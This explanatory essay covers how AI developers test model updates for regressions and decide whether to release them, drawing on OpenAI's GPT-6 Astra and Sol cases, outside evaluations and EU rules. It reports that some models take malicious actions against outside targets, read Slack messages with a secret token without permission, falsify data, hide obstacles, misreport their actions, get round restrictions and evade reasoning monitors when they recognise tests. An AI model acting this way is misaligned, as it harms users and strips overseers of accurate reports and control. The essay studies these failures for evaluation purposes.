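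The method can also find new problems. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, their automated search found it. They know of no other new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. One success in one known case is little evidence of how often the search would work.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method, at the scale it used, to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disaster occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. The conversations also come from people using the old model, who may ask for different things when they have a more capable one.

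### Conversations with simulated users

Replaying a conversation shows how the new model answers the last message, but not where the conversation would have gone next. To test that, a developer can have a second language model play the user and respond to each of the tested model's replies. OpenAI tests long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm this way, using simulated users that are deliberately difficult.

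The result depends on how the developer counts failures. OpenAI reports the share of the model's replies that are safe. Suppose every conversation has 20 replies, one of them unsafe. The score is 95%, even though every simulated person received an unsafe reply. For conversations about an emotional crisis, the share with no unsafe replies would be at least as informative.

Simulated users may not behave like real ones. This could be one reason why OpenAI's online tests did not show the self-harm regression that simulated users revealed in August 2026. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns to forecast ordinary ChatGPT use. Simulated users are therefore more useful for finding failures that build up over time than for estimating how common those failures are.

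Testers can also simulate an agent's surroundings. In September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that work continuously and handle a user's email, among other tasks. In each of 100 test runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. This tests repeated exposure much better than a single malicious email would, but even with no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3% per run.

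### Letting other people test the model

Outside testers may think of failures that the developer's staff do not. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to get harmful code into open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it took malicious actions in 2 of 500.

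OpenAI's own test for attacks on forbidden targets had recorded none by Astra. The two tests differ in many ways, and the institute is unsure how much Astra's behavior was influenced by its suspicion that it was in a simulation. Still, a developer that relied only on its own test would have seen a much more reassuring result.

Outside testers often have little time and limited access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo warned that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time.

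Outsiders also can't replay private conversations, which OpenAI acknowledges are often available only to the company that built the model. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that users had agreed to share. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, the researchers also picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. That is better than guessing and can suggest where to look more closely, but it isn't accurate enough to decide whether to release a model.

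In an opt-in trial, volunteers use a model early and can explain what they dislike about it, which they can't do with a thumbs-down. But volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, so a trial may include few parents or people who rarely use AI.

A staged rollout gives a model to more people in steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to paying subscribers and API customers. OpenAI continued testing GPT-5.6 during a limited preview before the wider release. A staged rollout limits the number of people a fault can harm, but only if the developer waits long enough to find the fault before expanding access.

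For example, suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations and the first group has 50,000 conversations a day. The chance of at least one failure is 39% on the first day and 97% within a week. If the developer releases the model to everyone after a day, and usage rises to 50 million conversations a day, it can expect 500 failures daily. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o reached all users within about a day, and OpenAI did not recognise the problem until that weekend.

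### Customers' own regression tests

A business that builds a model into its software knows its own tasks better than any model developer can. It can save a set of typical requests, define a good response to each, and run them whenever the model changes. Some customers already do this. The OpenAI announcement quotes the company that makes the coding agent Devin, which had tested Astra on its own internal benchmark.

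In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) explain why such tests are harder to design than ordinary software tests. They asked five OpenAI GPT-3.5 models to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, using four versions of the instructions. They treated each pair of models as a possible update and found that accuracy fell in about 59% of cases.

The same update could help one customer and hurt another, even if they use the model for the same task. When OpenAI replaced the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the June version, accuracy on one task fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a simple instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the instruction included two worked examples. Customers therefore have to test their own instructions, and may need to rewrite them after an update.

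Conventional software tests usually fail if a single result changes. That rule would be unworkable here, because about 11% of labels went from right to wrong. In 64% of these regressions, the model gave the same answer in all 20 trial runs, so customers can't find the fragile cases just by looking for inconsistent answers. Ma and colleagues recommend setting a limit on losses for each meaningful group of examples, such as toxic comments about politics. In their data from the software site GitHub, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of all discussions.

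Customers also need to choose the right measure. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments in the other data set were toxic, so a program that labelled every comment non-toxic would have been 95.9% accurate. That is better than any of the models, but the program would be useless to a moderator because it would miss every toxic comment.

Models have improved enormously since then, but such tests are still needed. Xu and Wu found reliable losses in every upgrade they studied in 2026. Tasks have also become longer. A customer's agent may now take dozens of steps, and testers who see only a correct final answer can miss a check that the agent skipped along the way.

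Software can now write some of these tests automatically. In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own saved instructions and code, called skills. Their system turns a skill's past successes and failures into tests of its final answers, the steps it must take and the mistakes it must avoid. If a revised skill doesn't pass, the system tries to repair it or restores the old version. With this system, agents kept 8 to 11 points more of their accuracy on old tasks but lost 0.8 to 1.5 points on new ones, and used about 14% more computing.

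The system keeps its tests fixed while it reviews a revision. When the researchers instead based the tests on the proposed change, 24% of accepted versions contained a regression, compared with 9% when the tests stayed fixed. Customers could likewise choose their tests before they see a new model's answers. However, the study never changed the underlying model, so it doesn't show how well the method would handle a model upgrade. The tests also couldn't protect the old tasks they didn't cover, which made up between 11% and 29% of the total, depending on how the researchers maintained the tests.

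### Staying on an old version

Testing is much easier if the model doesn't change without warning. In 2023, a customer who asked OpenAI's API for "gpt-3.5-turbo" got the company's current preferred version, which OpenAI could replace without notice. A customer who asked for "gpt-3.5-turbo-0613" got the June 13 version. Choosing a dated version, called version pinning, lets a business test the next model while its software continues to use the old one.

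Pinning only delays the change, because developers eventually retire old models. Ma and colleagues noted that OpenAI planned to retire four of the five models they studied in 2024, though the oldest dated only from March 2022. When that happens, a customer whose tests show a regression has to rewrite its instructions, switch supplier or accept worse performance.

Pinning a model version also doesn't protect a customer from changes to the servers or software around the model, like those that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 and 2026. Staying on an old version can mean keeping its weaknesses. A customer that stayed with GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid new formatting errors would have missed Astra's much better resistance to prompt injection.

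### What limits wider testing

Every new test takes time, and developers may need to run it hundreds of times as a product evolves. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its main benchmark had 519 questions and took about three hours to run. The researchers collected 574 runs over 52 days. At three hours each, running them one after another would take 1,722 hours, but 52 days contain only 1,248.

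One team looked for ways to estimate an agent's full score from fewer questions. They designed each method using the first half of the runs and tested it on the second half. The most accurate method chose each question based on the agent's earlier answers. With 200 questions, its estimate was off by an average of 1.03 percentage points, compared with 1.79 for randomly selected questions. The team instead chose a fixed set of questions of varying difficulty because it was simpler to operate.

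That is a good saving for routine checks, but a close estimate of the average can still miss a regression on any of the 319 questions left out. Another, riskier method reused old results for questions that the agent had consistently passed or failed, so if an update broke something that had always worked, the test would still record a pass. When this method ran only about a fifth of the questions, its estimates were off by 7.36 points on average. A developer could use a short test for each small change and the full test for releases.

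Privacy limits which users a test can represent. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who had agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Their forecasts may therefore be poor guides for a law firm that uploads contracts. The firm could fill part of that gap by replaying its own past requests, if it can do so without violating its clients' privacy.

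Tests also become less useful when new models score about the same as older ones. On HealthBench Consensus, one of OpenAI's tests of health answers, Astra and four earlier models all scored between 95.1 and 95.6 after the adjustment for length. On the harder HealthBench Professional, the same five models ranged from 51.8 to 64.7. OpenAI now recommends the harder test for measuring progress, and found that it better predicts results on other tests the company keeps in reserve.

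Once developers know a test, they can train models to pass it, deliberately or not. OpenAI wrote its tests of blocked commands and workplace warnings after it had finished training Astra, so Astra's good results can't come from training on them. OpenAI can't assume the same of its next model, because the developers will know both tests. To keep results trustworthy, developers need a supply of new tests that their training teams haven't seen.

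Models that recognise a test may behave differently than they would in real use. Realistic tests reduce this problem but do not remove it.

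## What should happen when a new model is worse at something?

Thorough testing will nearly always find something that a new model does worse than the old one. Xu and Wu used only three benchmarks and found reliable losses in every upgrade they studied. The developer then has to decide whether to release the model anyway, repair it first, add safeguards, limit who gets it or cancel the release. The table shows what Google and OpenAI did in five cases.

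| Model | What improved | What got worse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview (spring 2025) | Following instructions | Keeping to Google's safety rules | Released |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Factual accuracy, health answers | Simulated self-harm conversations, gore, sexual content | Released, with a promise to keep monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | General ability, especially working without human help | Staying within its authority, reporting what it had done | Cancelled |
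| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (October 2026) | Resistance to jailbreaks, refusing dangerous biology requests, admitting obstacles | Several tests for users under 18 | Released |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November 2026) | Avoiding improper actions in simulated workplaces | Mentioning obstacles, resisting jailbreaks | Released after changes to the models and to Codex |

### Releasing a model with known losses

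Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.5 Flash preview is an early example of a developer disclosing a safety regression. On automated safety tests, the model scored 4.1% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash for replies to text and 9.6% worse for replies to images. Google blamed the drop partly on false alarms by its graders and partly on the model's better instruction-following. A model that follows instructions more reliably will also follow forbidden ones more reliably, so the same change can raise one score and lower another. A business that sends only harmless requests would notice just the better instruction-following.

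The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to judge because two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm, but in live testing OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model and promised to keep monitoring it and to investigate why the results differed.

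OpenAI released Sol before it knew whether the simulated users were unrealistic or the live test was too small to show a real problem. Monitoring after release can answer that question, but only by observing people who may be in danger. OpenAI's promise would also have been stronger if it had included a failure rate at which the company would withdraw the model.

OpenAI handled Sol's two other safety regressions differently from each other. It described an extra filter to keep graphic sexual content from all ChatGPT users, but the extra protection it described for gore covered only users it believed to be under 18. That distinction may be reasonable, since many adults choose to read violent fiction, but it means OpenAI accepted more of the regression on gore.

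In October, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna replaced the August models in ChatGPT. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report by 鲍, lists many of the gains in OpenAI's system card. Both models resisted multi-message jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, however many attempts the attacker had. Sol's rate of unsafe responses to the most dangerous biology requests fell from 4.6% to 2.0%. Both models were also much more likely to tell the user when something had blocked a coding task.

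OpenAI's new models did worse than their predecessors on several of the under-18 tests. OpenAI said that one test was too sensitive to nicknames and that the scores did not account for a classifier that protects teenagers in the product. Parents had to decide whether to trust the lower scores or the company's reasons for discounting them.

### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

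According to Kanchwala in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the reasons were that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope it was given, and the other tested whether it accurately reported its actions.

These two faults are more dangerous together. Suppose an agent oversteps its authority in 2% of tasks and fails to report 10% of those cases. The user then has a hidden problem in 2 of every 1,000 tasks. If both rates double, that number quadruples to 8 in 1,000. This assumes that the two faults are independent. The number would be higher if the agent were more likely to conceal forbidden actions than permitted ones.

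GPT-6 Astra, the model customers kept, had faults of the same kind as the cancelled model, though Gangwar's headline could give the impression that only the cancelled model did. In OpenAI's own simulation, GPT-6 Astra used a secret token to read Slack messages without permission. Jain was comparing the two models, and OpenAI cancelled the new one because it was worse in these respects.

Cancelling the release also affected users less than it would have in August. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month and was already very capable, so most customers could keep working with it. OpenAI still went ahead with a smaller model with the same version number, GPT-6.1 Terra, and published its system card in October.

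### Releasing GPT-6.2 with repairs

Seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle they had run into, such as a missing file.

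Suppose a manager asks an agent to put September's sales into a report. The agent can't find the September file, uses August's figures and says the report is ready. The manager may then send out a false report. If the agent had mentioned the missing file, the manager would have lost only a few minutes.

OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, without retraining the models. But API customers don't get those instructions and would have to learn about the problem before they could add their own.

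OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to jailbreak, so it changed which high-risk requests they would refuse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the plain disclosure but noted that the change only partly solved the problem. A developer that repairs a model this way also needs to rerun its tests for needless refusals.

Like the cancelled model, the GPT-6.2 models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users what had happened. But there were sensible reasons to treat the two cases differently. The GPT-6.2 models had not also become worse at staying within limits, and OpenAI had found a partial remedy. A sceptic could reply that a company that has just cancelled one release will be under more pressure to approve the next. Outsiders could better judge between these explanations if OpenAI said in advance how large a loss on each test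 would stop a launch.

Mowshowitz doubts that similar alignment scores are good news. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its scores are therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same scores from a model that rarely recognised tests.

### Fixed minimums or a balance of gains and losses

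A developer can decide whether to accept a regression by adding up gains and losses, or it can set a minimum that the new model must meet however much it improves elsewhere. The minimum can be absolute, such as a score of 95%, or relative to the old model. A new model can meet one kind of minimum and fail the other.

| Test | Old model | New model | At least 95%? | At least as good as the old model? |
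|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to people in crisis | 99% | 96% | Yes | No |
| Obeying warnings | 60% | 80% | No | Yes |

An absolute minimum would allow the first change, even though it raises the failure rate from 1% to 4%. It would block the second, leaving people with the old model, which fails twice as often as the new one. To apply the minimum consistently, the developer would have to withdraw the old model too.

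A minimum set relative to the previous model avoids this problem but is easy to meet if that model was poor. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Sol and Luna met its standard for alignment after both did better than their GPT-5.6 counterparts across its set of alignment tests. In one test at maximum reasoning effort, Sol still got round restrictions in its environment 28% of the time, down from 34%, according to 鲍. Luna's rate fell from 27% to 15.9%. These were clear improvements, but an employer might not want an agent that gets round restrictions more than a quarter of the time, even if its predecessor did so more often.

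The reverse can happen to a model with a very good predecessor. Suppose one agent's failure rate rises from 2% to 4% while a cheaper agent's falls from 34% to 28%. A rule that only compares each agent with its predecessor would block the first and approve the second, even though the second fails seven times as often. A developer with several models on sale therefore has to compare each new one with the alternatives its customers would use, as well as with the previous model in the same line.

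Supporters of minimums can argue that some harms should not be accepted in exchange for improvements elsewhere. Better spreadsheets don't make up for encouraging a teenager to self-harm, and the benefit and the harm fall on different people. A minimum also gives safety staff a firm basis for objecting when a launch date is near. OpenAI had no such minimum for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update in April 2025, so good scores elsewhere could outweigh its testers' doubts.

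However, minimums still require trade-offs. Whoever sets a minimum of 95% has decided that one failure in 20 is acceptable and that 99% would be too much to ask. A model also fails whether it misses the minimum narrowly or badly. And if a developer sets many minimums, chance will block good models. Suppose a model's true score is 95.5% on each of ten independent tests with 300 prompts. It would fall below 95% on any one test about 28% of the time, and on at least one of the ten about 96% of the time.

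Repeating a failed test with fresh prompts would reduce these false alarms, provided the developer also repeats tests that the model barely passed. A non-inferiority test is one way to make the relative rule precise. The developer could keep a short list of minimums for the most serious harms, decide how to weigh other gains and losses against one another, and write both down before seeing the results. People would still argue about what belongs on the list, but they would do so before anyone knew which answer would favor launching the model.

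### The cost of keeping the old model

Holding back a model also harms people, although the harm is harder to see. If OpenAI had held back the August version of Sol, users would have missed a 68% reduction in the share of faulty answers to difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

Suppose people ask a million medical questions a day and the old model makes an error in 10% of its answers. A 68% reduction lowers this to 3.2%, which prevents 68,000 faulty answers a day. If people also have 10,000 conversations a day about self-harm, and the share with an unsafe reply rises from 1% to 2%, the new model adds 100 unsafe conversations a day. That is one for every 680 faulty medical answers prevented, so the release does more good than harm only if an unsafe conversation is less than 680 times as bad as the average faulty medical answer.

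People could reasonably disagree about that. Many factual errors are trivial, but some could lead a person to take the wrong dose of a medicine. An unsafe reply about self-harm might have no effect, or it might contribute to a death. The developer is also unsure how large either change is. OpenAI measured the 68% reduction on hard questions, so the improvement in ordinary use could be larger or smaller. Its two tests of self-harm gave conflicting results on whether the new model was worse.

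The developer can sometimes avoid the choice. If it can reliably recognise conversations about self-harm, it could send them to the old model and everything else to the new one. It would have to pay to run both, and a person whose distress becomes clear only in the tenth message would start with the new model. API customers can pin a dated version, but ChatGPT users usually have to take whatever OpenAI gives them, so a bad default is more serious for them.

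Delay also does less harm when a repair is likely to be quick. With the same invented figures, waiting a week would mean about 476,000 more faulty medical answers, while releasing now and repairing the fault a week later would mean about 700 more unsafe conversations. The ratio is still 680 to 1, so a short delay doesn't change which option is better. But a short delay limits the harm if the developer is wrong, and gives the developer time to find out whether the regression is real.

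### Judging the model or the whole product

OpenAI tests for forbidden content without system-level safeguards "to ensure the model's underlying behavior meets our safety bar", according to its August card. But when Sol did worse on sexual content, the same card cited a safeguard outside the model. OpenAI gave a similar reason for discounting some of the under-18 scores in October.

The company can reconcile these positions by treating the model's score as an early warning and basing its decision on the product's score. People use the whole product, so a filter that works reliably is as good for them as a better model. But the company then needs to test the whole product and publish both results. Otherwise readers know how much worse the model became but have to guess how much of that loss the filter prevents.

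On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and other features for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested the product from outside OpenAI. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. The institute ran a full set of tests in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts.

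The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer a user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute judged it should have. It also fell below the institute's fixed 95% threshold on three of five severe harms. Some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual roleplay, but others were worse than before the launch.

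The comparison does not show what caused those losses. OpenAI replaced the main ChatGPT model on August 6, after the institute's first tests had begun but before the teen features launched, so the new model, the features or both could have caused them. The distinction hardly matters to a parent, whose child uses the two together, but it matters to OpenAI because restoring the old model would not fix a faulty feature.

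The institute also found that some safeguards did not reach the teenagers and parents they were meant for. In repeated tests over many days, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged the claim. Testers received no parental alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

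These findings weaken the argument that a classifier for teenagers makes up for a worse model. Suppose teenagers get an unsafe reply in 1% of difficult conversations when the classifier is on and 10% when it is off. If it is on for 70% of them, the overall rate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7%. Most of the unsafe replies go to the 30% whom the product treats as adults and who are protected only by the model's own behaviour.

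The institute published the assessment on October 7, the day GPT-6 reached ChatGPT, so the results apply to the earlier models. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it controls what it publishes. Like results from OpenAI's hard cases, its results do not show how often an average teenager would get a bad answer. But the institute set a minimum, tested the product people use and repeated the tests after a change, which is more than most system cards do for under-18 protections.

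### Explaining a bad score afterwards

A developer that finds a fault in a test is right to point it out, but people look harder for faults in results they dislike. Suppose a new model performs the same as the old one on 20 tests, but faulty graders make it look worse on two and better on two others. If the developer investigates only the bad results, it will discount the two false losses and still report the two false gains.

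OpenAI also gave reasons to be cautious about a test on which its new models had improved, the October test on environmental restrictions. The models sometimes mistook the obstacles in that test for prompt injection attacks, and they were increasingly able to recognise when they were being tested. Because OpenAI questioned a favourable result, its other caveats are somewhat more credible.

A test that wrongly penalises harmless nicknames would penalise the old model for them too. This fault can therefore explain a fall in the score only if the new models used nicknames more often, or in ways that were more likely to be penalised. If so, the test detected a real change in behaviour, and the disagreement is about whether the change was harmful.

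OpenAI may well be right that a nickname is usually harmless. But one purpose of ChatGPT for Teens was to make the product behave less like a friend, and the institute found that it still talked like one when teenagers treated it like a person. A parent worried about emotional dependence might therefore count a pet name as a small failure. Whoever wrote the original test apparently thought something similar, at least for some cases.

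A developer can make such explanations easier to trust without publishing its prompts. It can correct the test, run it again on both models and publish the scores from before and after the correction. It could also ask people who don't know which model wrote which reply to judge whether the disputed answers are harmful. If the explanation is that a classifier was missing, the developer can turn the classifier on and repeat the test.

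Disclosure is most useful when people can act on it. OpenAI published both the August and October cards on the day it released the models, so outsiders learned about the regressions after it had decided to release them. An API customer could still wait before switching, and a parent could change a child's settings, but the parent would have to read a technical document to know why.

Disclosure may also punish the wrong companies. A developer that tests for emotional reliance and reports that its new model did worse may get bad headlines, while one that never ran the test gets none. If customers and journalists treat every reported regression as a scandal, companies will have a reason to test less or describe their results vaguely. The remedy is to ask every developer to report results from the same tests, along with the sample sizes and the limits it set beforehand.

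### OpenAI's reviews and the EU's rules for updates

In November 2026, OpenAI described a process with decisions at several stages. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The company also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

It is important to review a model before staff can use it, because an agent that oversteps its authority could damage the company's own systems during employee testing, even if the public release is later cancelled. A safety case can deal with a regression better than a table of scores, because the company has to explain why the loss is acceptable and which safeguards the argument depends on. But a persuasive argument can be unsound, so the safety case's value depends heavily on who reviews it and whether they can reject it.

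The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and addresses "systemic" risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. It names cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it asks companies to look for other risks.

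Under the code, a company can do less for an update that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code's publication or have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. For the risk in question, the update must then meet three conditions:

- The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
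- On light, up-to-date benchmarks relevant to that risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences or small gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, for example in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

If the update qualifies, the company doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk. The rule is relative, and here a higher score is a bad sign because the benchmarks measure abilities that someone could misuse. A model with new abilities like those expected of GPT-6.1 Astra would probably not qualify, particularly for loss of control, since its developer knew it was more likely to overstep its authority.

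A small update to a chat model might easily qualify for the exemption and still be worse for many of its users. The code's light benchmarks would not detect a date in the wrong format or a higher bill. A moderate rise in unsafe replies to teenagers might not count as a systemic risk, so a model could be "similarly safe or safer" under the code's much narrower definition when a parent would disagree. The exemption is still reasonable for its purpose, because repeating every outside test for biological weapons risks after a change in tone would waste scarce expertise.

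### Who should make the decision?

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra and for earlier pauses in its development of new models. But Jackson argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

The case for an outside decision is strongest when the company gains from a release and other people bear the risk. OpenAI earns money from a more capable agent, but an agent that exceeds its authority may harm a customer or someone whose system it enters. OpenAI also chooses the tests, sets the standard and interprets the results. It made a cautious choice in September, but nothing in this arrangement ensures that it will do so again, or that a competitor with a similar model would do the same.

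OpenAI has responded in part by calling for the industry to "pace" AI development. An agreement to do this could reduce the pressure on any one company to release a model because its rivals might. But the decision to release would be independent only if someone outside the companies could check the evidence and enforce the result. The Youth AI Safety Institute, for example, could urge OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT to teenagers, but couldn't require it to.

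Outside review would also have problems. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, and a regulator with equally little time would mostly be checking the developer's paperwork. OpenAI released new or updated models every month from August to November 2026. If each one needed months of review, people would have to live with the old versions' faults for longer, and developers might delay safety fixes to avoid another review.

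A regulator could concentrate on large increases in ability and on losses in a few serious areas, and let developers handle the rest under published rules. It could also require a developer to file its minimums before testing begins. The developer would still run most of the tests, but the regulator would know if it lowered a minimum after seeing a bad result.
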